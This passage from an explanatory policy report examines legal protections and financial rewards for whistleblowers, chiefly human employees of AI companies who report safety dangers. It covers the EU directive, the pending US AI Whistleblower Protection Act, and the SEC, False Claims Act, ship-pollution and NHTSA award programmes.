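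The EU whistleblower directive covers almost anyone who learned of a problem through work, including contractors, former staff, job applicants, shareholders and unpaid trainees. Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Workers can also go straight to the authorities. If they are treated badly after reporting, a court presumes the employer was retaliating until the employer proves otherwise. No contract can waive these rights.

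People may also go public in some cases, such as when they reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time, or when they have reasonable grounds to believe the public interest is in imminent or obvious danger. The American statutes described above offer no comparable protection for going to the press.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language, and staff can ask the sender questions through an encrypted inbox. The office can demand documents from companies, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. A researcher in San Francisco could also use the channel, but the EU's whistleblower directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it would probably not protect that researcher from dismissal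 by an American employer.

### The federal bill

No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Chuck Grassley of Iowa, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025. It would protect people who report violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect those who report security weaknesses that could let anyone, including a foreign state, steal a model. Bullock and Arnold note that the bill would probably not cover fears about highly speculative future harms, or disclosures to the media or watchdog groups.

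Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) gives the deadline as six years. A worker who won could get the job back with double the lost pay, according to *S. 1792*, a summary by the bill-tracking site Legisletter. No contract could waive these rights. The bill offers whistleblowers no financial reward.

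The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has made little progress. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day it was introduced. Twenty-two groups sent a letter of support to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office. In late September 2026, before Congress left for the midterm elections, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any single senator can block, according to the CBS News article *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500.

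The next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 with Democrats in control of both chambers, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by then. It could return, since half its original sponsors were Democrats, but it would have to start again.

In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, also offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes that bill as in difficulty in mid-November, with the two chambers yet to agree on a text and on how much to spend.

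| Law | Whom it protects | Danger that breaks no law | Where a protected report can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Employees in any industry | No | Government or managers |
| California, SB 53 | AI staff who handle critical safety risks | Only catastrophic risks | Attorney general, federal authorities or managers |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees in any industry | Yes | Government or managers |
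| New York Labor Law | Employees, former employees and contractors | Yes | Public bodies or supervisors |
| EU directive | Almost anyone with a work connection | Not by itself | Managers or authorities, and the public in some cases |
| Grassley's bill (not law) | AI company staff, past and present | Yes | Federal officials, Congress or managers |

### Rival bills in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that included its own whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest of the proposals and praise the House draft with more reservations. They approve of several features of the proposals, such as requiring only that whistleblowers reasonably believe what they report, protecting reports made inside the company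 as well as outside it, and barring contracts that force disputes into private arbitration.

Sources differ on whether Grassley's original bill covers contractors. Sayidali and colleagues present covering them as an improvement that the defence amendment makes on the bill, while The Legal 500 reads the original bill as already covering independent contractors.

Sayidali and colleagues think all the proposals have gaps. The proposals would make a silencing agreement unenforceable but, unlike the SEC's rule, would not punish a company for imposing one. They don't cover unpaid academics or outside testers, whose access a company can withdraw if they find something inconvenient. They also don't state that taking back equity counts as retaliation. A court might read them that way, or it might decide that shares in a private company are too speculative to value. Since OpenAI threatened to take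 back equity, it would be odd to leave this question to a judge when one added sentence would settle it.

The House draft's safety rules have since moved into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the bill was waiting for a hearing and that Obernolte hoped for a floor vote on a combined package in December. The bill could affect whistleblowers even through sections that don't refer to them. According to Broadband Breakfast, section 9(b) would bar states from imposing their own risk transparency, audit and incident reporting requirements on developers.

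If that section cancelled the duty to follow a published framework, an engineer in California could no longer report a skipped test as a breach of SB 53. She would need to find a breach of the new federal rules or rely on the catastrophic-risk test. According to Trahan's November summary, the bill would let more protective state laws stand, so the effect depends on wording Congress has not yet settled.

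### Trade secrets and a secure office

AI companies have secrets worth protecting. In LawAI's example, if a law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could hire a rival's engineer and obtain the rival's technical secrets by presenting the disclosures as whistleblowing. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. This second risk is more serious because the public would share the harm.

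Since 2016, the US Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover an engineer who sends an agency confidential test results about a dangerous but legal release. Even if a new law stopped her employer from dismissing her, the company might still argue that it could sue her for disclosing the secret. Congress could remove this doubt by extending the immunity to confidential reports of serious danger.

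LawAI recommends that a federal law create a formal reporting channel, such as a hotline or a government office that knows how to handle sensitive material. In 2025 it suggested the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which was then responsible for collecting reports from frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act would create another candidate, an under secretary of commerce for AI security. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) outlines the position's duties. The bill would also let the commerce secretary restrict a company's development work if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so a report to that department might reach somebody able to act on it.

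A secure office resolves most of the companies' objection. The engineer's report needs only the model's name, the date on the test result and the passage in the framework that requires a newer result. It doesn't need the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or the training method. Investigators who want technical details can ask the company for them under whatever legal powers they have.

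LawAI adds that companies would be more reassured if the office were the only protected channel. That would be bad for whistleblowers, because an official may lack the expertise to understand a report, or political leaders may not want to hear it. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" that month, and by the end of it had signed a safety accord with the leading companies. An engineer could reasonably wonder how her report would be received. Grassley's bill would also let her go to Congress. The EU directive goes further by letting her go public if the authorities fail to act in time, which gives them a reason to respond.

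## How government rewards for whistleblowers work and what they have achieved

Government award programmes pay whistleblowers a share of the penalties collected because of their reports. These payments can leave a whistleblower better off than before she spoke, while a law against retaliation can at best restore her earlier position. Grassley's AI bill offers no such payment, but the United States already pays for reports of securities fraud, false billing of the government, pollution by ships and dangerous cars. The evidence that awards work is fairly strong for fraud and much weaker for physical danger.

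### From tip to payment at the SEC

Congress created the SEC's programme in 2010, after the financial crisis. Anyone who knows of a possible breach of securities law can send the agency a tip, even if they have never worked for the company. A whistleblower who wants to stay anonymous must act through a lawyer, who submits the tip and passes on the agency's questions. The whistleblower has to give her name to the SEC before it pays her, but the agency doesn't publish it.

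The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) sets out the main conditions for an award. The whistleblower must come forward voluntarily, before the SEC or certain other authorities ask her about the matter. Her information must be original, meaning that it comes from her own knowledge or analysis, and it must lead to a successful enforcement action with penalties and repayments of more than $1 million. Staff whose job is compliance or internal audit face extra restrictions. According to Covington's *NHTSA Publishes Whistleblower Program Final Rule* (2024), the SEC feared that paying them would encourage them to undermine their company's own procedures.

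When a case passes the $1 million threshold, the SEC posts a notice online. Whistleblowers then have 90 days to apply for an award, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*. SEC staff recommend granting or refusing an award, and the commission decides. By law, an award must be between 10% and 30% of the money collected.

If a company pays a $10 million penalty because of one person's tip, her award would be between 10% and 30% of the penalty, or $1 million to $3 million. Since December 2020, the SEC has presumed that a whistleblower should get the full 30% if the maximum award is unlikely to exceed $5 million, provided she took no part in the wrongdoing, did not delay unreasonably and did not interfere with the company's internal reporting system. If she met these conditions, she could expect $3 million, of which a lawyer working for a third of the award would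 take $1 million.

Several things could reduce her award. If the company can pay only $4 million of the penalty, 30% is $1.2 million. Two whistleblowers in the same case would share one award. If the penalty had been exactly $1 million, she would get nothing. The SEC describes a whistleblower who identified important witnesses and documents and saved its staff a lot of time, but received no payment because the agency had not yet collected any money.

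The SEC pays whistleblowers from a fund financed by penalties on lawbreakers, so awards don't reduce what it returns to investors who lost money. The fund held about $319 million at the end of September 2025.

### What the SEC has paid out

The SEC had awarded $2.2 billion to whistleblowers by September 2024, according to Outten & Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Program 2024 Results* (2025). Adding the annual figures for the next two years from National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* brings the total to about $2.4 billion.

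| Year to 30 September | Tips received | Enforcement actions | Awards to whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | 784 | about $600 million |
| 2024 | 24,000 | 583 | $255 million |
| 2025 | 27,000 | 456 | about $60 million |
| 2026 | 26,000 | 348 | about $158 million |

A few huge cases account for much of the variation in yearly totals. One award of $279 million in May 2023 made up almost half of that year's total. The number of people paid has changed less. It was 47 in 2024, 48 in 2025 and 65 in 2026, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). Smoak's law firm, which represents whistleblowers, thinks the SEC has become stingier.

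Over the next few years, smaller penalties may limit whistleblower awards more than stinginess by the SEC. The agency obtained orders for about $860 million in 2026, excluding money that a court treated as already paid in another case. Even if it collected the full amount and every case came from a whistleblower's tip, awards at the 30% maximum would total $258 million. Awards usually come years after the tip, so today's smaller cases will probably reduce payments later in the decade.

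An engineer deciding whether to risk her career by reporting wrongdoing would be unwise to count on an award, because the odds of getting one are poor. In 2025, the SEC granted awards to 48 people and refused them to 275, so about 15% of the claimants it ruled on succeeded. Most people who send a tip never get as far as making a claim.

### Suing on the government's behalf

An SEC whistleblower can do little if the agency ignores her, but the False Claims Act, which dates from the Civil War, lets whistleblowers go to court themselves. They can sue people and companies that knowingly cheat the federal government, for example by billing it for medical treatment that patients never received. The whistleblower files this *qui tam* suit on the government's behalf, and it stays secret at first while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over. If the department declines,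 the whistleblower can usually continue alone.

The whistleblower typically receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered, with higher shares for those who proceed without the government. The act also triples the damages, so a court could order a hospital that overcharged the government by $10 million to pay $30 million plus penalties. A whistleblower who won that case without the government and received a 25% share would get at least $7.5 million, but she and her lawyers would have had to pay for years of litigation with no guarantee of winning.

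The sums recovered under the False Claims Act are larger than the SEC's. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports that whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits that year, and that suits filed by whistleblowers then and in earlier years accounted for more than $5.3 billion of the $6.8 billion total. Some of this money may never be collected. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the total includes a $1.6 billion judgment against the drug company Janssen, which has appealed.

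Senator Grassley led the 1986 reform that increased the False Claims Act's rewards for whistleblowers. The Justice Department has since recovered or won judgments for more than $85 billion under the act. But defendants argue that letting private citizens sue to enforce federal law is unconstitutional, and in 2024 a district judge in Florida agreed. An appeals court reversed that ruling in September 2026, as National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo* recounts, but it left two other constitutional arguments for the lower court to decide. At least three Supreme Court justices have expressed doubts about these suits.

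Another limitation is that the act protects only the government's money, so a company that endangers the public without cheating the government isn't liable under it.

### Ships that dump oil at sea

The engine room of a large ship produces oily waste water. International rules require the crew to clean it before pumping it overboard or to keep it for disposal on land, and to record what they did in an oil record book. Some crews instead fit a bypass, known as a "magic pipe", that sends the waste straight into the sea. An inspector in port may see nothing wrong, but the ship's engineers know about the pipe.

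The US Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships allows a judge to award up to half of a fine under the act to people whose information led to a conviction. The United States often has no power to prosecute a foreign ship for dumping in international waters, but it can prosecute the operator for bringing a false oil record book into an American port. A few photographs of the pipe used for the dumping may be enough to show that the book is false.

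In 2007 the tanker company Overseas Shipholding Group agreed to pay $37 million over offences on several ships, and a judge awarded 12 crew members $437,500 each. Their awards totalled $5.25 million, or about 14% of what the company paid. In 2016 Princess Cruise Lines agreed to pay $40 million after a newly hired engineer found a magic pipe on one of its ships, quit when the ship reached England and reported the pipe. He later received about $1 million, or 2.5%. These shares are well below half because such settlements usually cover offences under other laws too.

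Even the smaller sums equal many years' pay for a junior seafarer, who may never get another job at sea after reporting an employer. The National Whistleblower Center found that whistleblowers helped in roughly three quarters of the prosecutions it reviewed. The centre campaigns for rewards, but the high share is plausible because outsiders have few other ways to learn about dumping. The share does not measure how much dumping the awards have prevented.

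### The Hyundai and Kia case

The only American award programme designed mainly to prevent deaths and injuries covers motor vehicles. Congress created it in 2015 for employees and contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) may pay them 10% to 30% of the cash it collects if their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million.

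Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai in South Korea, told NHTSA in 2016 that the company was doing too little about a fault in its Theta II engines, which could seize up or catch fire. He relied on a report that Hyundai's quality team had prepared for managers, according to Claims Journal (2021). Hyundai dismissed him that year, accusing him of leaking trade secrets.

NHTSA opened an investigation in 2017. It concluded that Hyundai and its affiliate Kia had been too slow to recall more than 1.6 million vehicles and had given the agency inaccurate information. In November 2020 the two companies agreed to penalties of $210 million. A year later, NHTSA awarded Kim more than $24 million, the maximum share allowed.

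The maximum award was 30% of $81 million, the part of the $210 million settlement that the companies had paid in cash. Kia, for example, paid $27 million upfront, had to spend $16 million on safety measures and would owe another $27 million only if it broke certain conditions, according to NHTSA. If all $210 million had counted, Kim could have received $63 million. A regulator that makes a company spend more on safety and pay less in cash therefore reduces the whistleblower's award.

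A similar problem arises when a carmaker responds well. If Hyundai had recalled the cars as soon as NHTSA called, drivers would have been safer, but there might have been no penalty and no reward for Kim. The programme ties rewards to penalties, which are usually a reasonable measure of how useful information about fraud is, but a worse measure for information about danger.

NHTSA's *Whistleblower Program* still listed only one award, Kim's, in March 2026, more than ten years after Congress acted. NHTSA did not issue final rules until December 2024. It also kept the right to decide case by case whether to pay, whereas the SEC must pay everyone who qualifies. According to Whistleblower Network News' *After 8 Year Delay NHTSA Publishes Final Rules*, advocates argued that every other programme with discretionary awards had failed. This is too strong, since judges have discretion over the ship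 awards and have often granted them. A shortage of large penalties in vehicle cases may be just as important a reason for the lack of NHTSA awards.

### What studies have found

The totals don't show whether rewards cause anyone to come forward, because some of these people would have reported anyway. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) investigated this question by identifying who exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

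Employees exposed 41% of the health-care frauds in the sample and 14% of the others. Rewards may explain the difference. Because the government pays for so much treatment, employees who report health-care fraud can often seek a reward under the False Claims Act, while employees in most other industries at the time could expect none. But the sample contained few health-care cases, and fraud in health care may also be easier for staff to spot. A nurse, for example, can see that a patient never had the scan on the bill.

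The study also found that in 82% of the cases where an employee was named, that person said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had been given very different duties as a result of reporting. This was before the SEC's programme existed, but it helps to explain why small rewards would probably do little to encourage reporting.

*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) came closer to isolating the effect of money. Federal appeals courts have interpreted the False Claims Act differently, so whistleblowers could expect a better payout in some parts of the country than in others. Where the incentives were stronger, people filed more suits. The government also investigated the suits for longer and joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in a settlement. Both shares should have fallen if bigger rewards had mainly attracted worthless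 claims.

Rewards might also prevent fraud by making managers worry that someone will report it. Berger and Lee (2022) tested this in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* Some states already had their own false claims laws, which could apply to companies whose shares the state's pension fund held. The SEC's new programme therefore changed little for those companies compared with the rest. Comparing the two groups before and after 2010, Berger and Lee estimated that the programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22% at the companies newly exposed to rewards.

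That is a large effect for a programme that pays a few dozen people a year, but it is harder to verify than the other results because nobody can observe every fraud. If companies became better at hiding fraud after 2010, some of the apparent fall would not be real. The comparison with companies already exposed to state laws helps only if both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

### The British case against rewards

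British regulators examined the American schemes and rejected paying whistleblowers. In July 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority told Parliament's Treasury Committee that they had seen no evidence that rewards brought in more or better reports. They warned that rewards would benefit only the few people whose information led to a fine, cost a lot to administer, encourage malicious reports and entrapment, and weaken companies' own reporting systems. They also thought a court might distrust a witness who stood to gain from the verdict.

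*Myths and Numbers on Whistleblower Rewards* (2021), by the economists Theo Nyreröd and Giancarlo Spagnolo, compared such claims with the research and with American agencies' data. They concluded that the evidence contradicted several of the regulators' main claims. The central claim, that there was no evidence of benefit, was already weak in 2014. The SEC's programme was only three years old then, but Dyck and colleagues had published their findings in 2010.

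Experience has also weakened the argument that rewards cost too much. By 2021, cases that used information from successful whistleblowers had led to orders to pay nearly $5 billion, of which more than $1.3 billion had gone or was due to go to harmed investors (SEC, 2021). Nobody knows how much of this the SEC would have recovered without tips, but penalties fund the programme, so it can hardly be a large burden on taxpayers.

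The regulators were right that most whistleblowers get no reward. This is a good argument for protecting everyone who reports in good faith, but governments can offer both protection and rewards, as the United States does for securities fraud.

#### False and worthless reports

Rewards do seem to come with a lot of useless tips. Two people sent the SEC more than 14,000 of the 24,980 tips it received in 2024, and about 12,000 of the 27,000 in 2025. Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program* notes that the same two sent nearly 7,000 in 2023, and concludes that the real number of tips had levelled off since 2022. Without those two people, the total did level off, from about 12,300 at most in 2022 to 11,400 in 2023 and 11,000 in 2024, but it jumped to about 15,000 in 2025.

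AI may be responsible for part of the recent growth. Whistleblowers' lawyers say AI is producing a surge of tips, some of which may turn into strong cases (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*). AI has also made convincing but empty complaints much easier to write. The SEC can permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five claimants in 2025. But that rule applies to award claims, so it may not stop someone who sends thousands of tips and never applies for an award.

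Rewards encourage malicious lies less than they encourage useless tips. A liar gets paid only if investigators confirm the story and the company pays a penalty, and lying to a federal agency is a crime. Dyck and colleagues also found no sign that health care, with its large rewards, had more frivolous suits than other industries. A false accusation can still hurt an innocent company, particularly in a False Claims Act suit that later becomes public. SEC investigations usually stay confidential unless the agency brings a case.

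Paying whistleblowers can make their testimony less credible, but this matters less when they lead investigators to documents. A jury may doubt an engineer's account of a meeting if believing it would earn her $3 million. It has less reason to doubt a dated test report that investigators obtained from the company because she told them where to look.

#### Waiting for the penalty to grow

A reward set as a percentage of the penalty gives people a reason to let the wrongdoing continue. Suppose reporting a fraud today would lead to a $10 million penalty, and waiting a year would increase it to $16 million. A 30% reward would rise from $3 million to $4.8 million.

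Waiting is risky because a colleague may report first. If there is a one-in-four chance of that, the expected award from waiting a year is $3.6 million, still more than the $3 million from reporting today. But the SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay. If it cut the share to 20%, the expected award would fall to $2.4 million, and the whistleblower would do better to report today.

So the penalty for delay matters a great deal, but it works only if the SEC can tell when a whistleblower learned of the fraud. The agency reduced eight awards for delay in 2025, so some whistleblowers do wait, but many have reasons other than greed, such as fear or the hope that managers will act. There seems to be no good measure of how often people wait for the money.

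Delay is more serious when the danger is physical, because a defrauded investor can sometimes recover the money, but a driver killed by an engine fire cannot be brought back. A fixed payment for early warning would remove the reason to wait, but none of the American programmes described here offers one.

#### Going around the company

Companies fear that staff who could earn millions from a regulator will stop telling their managers about problems. The SEC does not require an internal report, but it may increase the award of someone who makes one. If that person goes to the SEC within 120 days, the agency treats her as having reported on the day she told the company, so a colleague who went to the SEC in the meantime does not count as having reported first.

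These rules seem to work reasonably well. According to AIWI, about 75% of the SEC's successful whistleblowers had first reported internally. This may overstate how common internal reporting is, since people who reported internally first may have had better evidence or earned credit for doing so. But the figure makes it unlikely that rewards have made internal channels irrelevant.

A 2018 Supreme Court ruling, however, gives employees a non-financial reason to report outside the company. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*, the court held that the 2010 law protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells her manager first must therefore rely on other laws for protection until she contacts the agency.

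The vehicle programme is stricter. An employee must normally report internally first, but only if the company has a channel that protects staff from retaliation. Carmakers that want to hear about a problem before the regulator does therefore have to build a channel that staff can trust. During consultation, some commenters wanted to make internal reports compulsory in every case, and one proposed a waiting period so that the company could act. Covington reports that NHTSA refused both requests, reasoning that a manufacturer can fix a fault just as quickly when the agency already knows about it.

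NHTSA also decided to pay directors and compliance staff on the same terms as everyone else. These people are often the first to see the evidence, and the case for excluding them is weaker when the danger is more serious. The SEC's concern about them is still understandable, because a company needs to be able to trust its auditors.

#### Money and conscience

The last worry is that rewards might deter people who would have reported because it was right, if others would think they did it for the money. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment on this question. Participants played managers, employees and members of the public. A manager could break a rule, which benefited the firm and cost the public money, and an employee could report it at some personal cost. The researchers varied whether whistleblowers received a reward, whether the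 public could express approval or disapproval of them, and how much the public knew about the harm.

Rewards made people much more likely to report and did not substantially weaken the effect of public judgement. The prospect of being judged encouraged employees to report when the public understood the harm, but discouraged them when it did not. A reward might therefore matter more to someone deciding whether to reveal a technical danger that few people understand than to someone deciding whether to reveal an obvious theft.

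Feldman and Lobel's *The Incentives Matrix* (2010) is less reassuring. They asked more than 2,000 people how they would respond to misconduct at work under different legal rules, and concluded that a reward may be unnecessary or even do harm where people already feel a strong moral duty to report. Their participants answered questions about imaginary cases, while those in Butler and colleagues' experiment made choices involving small sums of real money. Neither group risked losing a career, and to someone who does, a payment may feel less like a bribe and more like compensation, which is how Kim described his award.

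### What Britain did next

British policy has since moved towards rewards, though not in the area the 2014 advice covered. The Competition and Markets Authority already paid people who exposed cartels, and in 2023 it raised the maximum reward from £100,000 to £250,000. In 2024 the director of the Serious Fraud Office publicly called for paying whistleblowers.

The larger change came in tax, where HM Revenue and Customs had long paid informants at its discretion, but only about £1 million a year in total. In November 2025 it launched a scheme that openly follows the American model. Informants can receive 15% to 30% of the extra tax collected if their information brings in at least £1.5 million. On a recovery of £10 million, that would be £1.5 million to £3 million, close to what the SEC would pay on a penalty of the same size.

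The UK's Financial Conduct Authority does not appear to have adopted whistleblower rewards. However, a banker in London can qualify for an American award by reporting a fraud on investors to the SEC, if the fraud breaks US securities law. The United Kingdom was among the countries from which the SEC received the most tips in 2025.

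## Whether rewards could work for AI safety concerns

A successful tip to Britain's tax scheme brings in money that the government can share with the whistleblower, but a report about AI safety often wouldn't. Many dangerous decisions at an AI company break no law and so lead to no penalty, and others break laws that carry small fines. California's SB 53 caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation and pays whistleblowers no share of it. A share of 10% to 30%, like the SEC's, would be $100,000 to $300,000 of that maximum. A single violation wouldn't qualify for a reward under the SEC's rules, which require the penalties in a case to exceed $1 million.

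The best outcome may also produce no penalty, as with a carmaker that recalls its cars promptly. If the hypothetical engineer's report leads the company to run a new weapons test before the release, there may be no fine for her to share.

### When money alone would be enough

An award makes up for the financial risk of reporting only if the penalty on the company is large enough. Let *p* be the chance that a report leads to an award, *S* the penalty and *s* the whistleblower's share of it. Her expected award is *psS*. If *q* is the chance of retaliation and *L* is what it would cost her, her expected loss is *qL*. She can therefore expect to gain money by reporting only if *psS* > *qL*, or equivalently *S* > *qL*/(*ps*).

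In an invented example, the engineer has a 20% chance of an award worth 30% of the penalty, and a 40% chance of retaliation that costs her $3 million in equity. Her expected loss is $1.2 million. Her expected award is 6% of the penalty (20% of 30%), so the penalty must exceed $20 million for the award to outweigh the loss. With SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, her expected award would be $60,000, a twentieth of her expected loss.

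The loss of $3 million is high but not absurd. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, 44% to 57% of it in equity. Four years of that equity would be worth between $1 million and $1.3 million, and more if the share price rose. Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. The 20% chance of an award is probably generous, because the SEC refuses most claims and most tips never lead to one. If the chance of an award is 15% and the chance of retaliation is 60%, the penalty must exceed $40 million.

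Most people would turn the bet down even at break-even. With a $20 million penalty, and assuming that retaliation doesn't affect the chance of an award, the engineer has a 32% chance of losing $3 million and receiving nothing. She has a 20% chance of a $6 million award, which would probably arrive years later.

The calculation leaves out legal fees, lost friendships and the effect on her health. It also ignores the risk that her report harms the company and lowers the value of the shares she keeps, even if nobody retaliates. For some staff, the greatest risk is having to leave the country. Ganz and Koch point out that many technology workers in the United States are not citizens and could lose their right to stay along with their job. They propose giving whistleblowers in that position temporary permission to stay.

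The calculation also leaves out conscience, which instead reduces the award needed. Suppose the engineer cares enough about the danger to accept an expected loss of $1 million. An award then has to cover only the remaining $200,000, and the penalty needed falls from $20 million to about $3.3 million. An award far too small to persuade somebody who cares only about money might therefore persuade somebody who already wants to report.

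### What 30 whistleblowers can tell us

Beri and Baker studied what motivates whistleblowers. They randomly selected 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. For each case they filled in up to 58 fields using interviews, news reports and academic work, and gave a range where the sources were unclear. Seventeen of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation and another three may have, so the rate is 57% to 67%.

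At least 87% of the whistleblowers had a moral motive, 27% had a financial one and at least a third had a grudge. Many had more than one motive. Money may have been the only motive in just one case, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme. People tend to describe their own motives as noble, so Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case. They also cite a study by Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) of 26 whistleblowers in the drug industry, whose main motives were integrity, justice and altruism, although all of them had filed lawsuits that could pay them. Half reported health problems caused by stress.

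Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a percentage of the penalty, but their data provide little evidence for or against this. By their count, only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal route that could have paid them. One of the four was John Barnett of Boeing, who had filed a retaliation complaint, which can bring compensation but not an award. The 27% with a financial motive include people who hoped for some benefit from their own employer, as an internal auditor might. Only five people, or 17%, had a financial motive that came from outside the organisation.

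The sample also includes nobody who kept quiet. If nearly everyone who spoke up did so for moral reasons, money may be unnecessary. But awards were rarely available, so it is equally possible that people who needed the money stayed silent, and an award would reach them. Evidence about colleagues who knew and said nothing could help settle this. Beri and Baker collected some, but it was too sparse and imprecise to publish as separate data.

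Their argument for rewards therefore depends mostly on other work: economic theory, a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report, and the SEC's record. This evidence is decent, but much of it concerns fraud, and only six of the 30 cases were mainly about safety violations.

The sample also favours well-known cases. Whistleblowers who lose their jobs or receive death threats are more likely to make the news than those whose managers thank them, so the true rate of retaliation is probably below 57%. Beri and Baker acknowledge the bias towards well-known and successful cases, and they think it largely explains why only 13% of the whistleblowers in their sample sought anonymity.

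The data are more useful on what held people back. Fear of retaliation was present in at least 43% of cases, social pressure in at least 47%, and doubt that anybody would act on the report in at least 40%. The true figures could be far higher, because the sources often didn't mention these factors. An award does little to overcome doubt, because it is paid as a share of the penalty, and somebody who expects the authorities to ignore her report expects no penalty.

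### Seven ways to pay

Lawmakers and donors could pay AI whistleblowers, or compensate them for their losses, in several ways, only some of which require a legal violation and a fine.

| Design | Who pays | What triggers payment | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI whistleblower office that shares fines | The company that broke the law | A penalty under an AI law | The danger is legal or the fine is small |
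| Fund that pools fines | Companies fined in earlier cases | A confirmed danger, even without a new fine | The fund is empty when the first warning comes |
| Fixed award | Taxpayers, or a levy on AI companies | An agency confirms a serious problem | Officials disagree about what counts |
| Replacement of lost equity | The employer | A finding of retaliation | Years of litigation over shares that are hard to value |
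| Private legal and income support | Donors | A whistleblower's need | Too little money |
| Securities award | A company that broke securities law | A large enough SEC penalty | The company told investors the truth, or nothing |
| Export-control award | A company or smuggler | A penalty for an illegal export | Most dangerous models involve no illegal export |

#### A share of larger fines

Beri and Baker propose a central office that would receive tips about breaches of AI rules, investigate them and pay for the useful ones. They suggest paying a larger share of fines than the SEC's 10% to 30%, unless the fines are large enough to make up the difference. They draw on a model by the economist Yehonatan Givati, in which the best reward rises with what the company gains by breaking the law and what the whistleblower loses by reporting, both of which are high in AI.

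The reward must be smaller than the fine. If the fine were $1 million and the reward $1.2 million, a company and one of its employees could stage a violation, pay the fine, collect the reward and split the remaining $200,000. Because of this limit, giving the employee a larger share can't make up for a small fine. Even if the engineer received all of SB 53's $1 million fine, her expected award would be $200,000, against an expected loss of $1.2 million.

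Fines linked to revenue would change this. If a company with $5 billion in revenue had to pay 1% of it, the fine would be $50 million and a 30% share would be $15 million. With a 20% chance of an award, the engineer's expected gain would be $3 million, well above her expected loss.

AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) would add a penalty of up to 1% of worldwide revenue to Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The bill forbids retaliation but not unsafe releases, so the fine would presumably punish a company for how it treated the whistleblower. Ganz and Koch also want revenue-based fines for retaliation, and would prefer the money to go to the person harmed. It is worth compensating people whose employers punished them, but this would offer nothing to someone who gives a useful warning and keeps her job.

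An office would also need staff who can understand the tips. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC had only 30 to 50 staff to sift tens of thousands of tips a year. An AI office would get fewer tips, but its staff would have to judge, for example, whether the results of last year's weapons test still apply to this year's model. Beri and Baker also propose an advice service to tell potential whistleblowers whether they have reasonable grounds for concern. This may be the most useful part of the proposal, because about half the insiders in AIWI's first survey doubted that they could judge this themselves, and the service could help people even when no fine is likely.

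Beri and Baker suggest introducing a reward programme gradually, because companies might cite generous rewards as a reason to resist audits. They know of only one other paper on designing whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more theoretical than their own.

#### Paying when there is no fine

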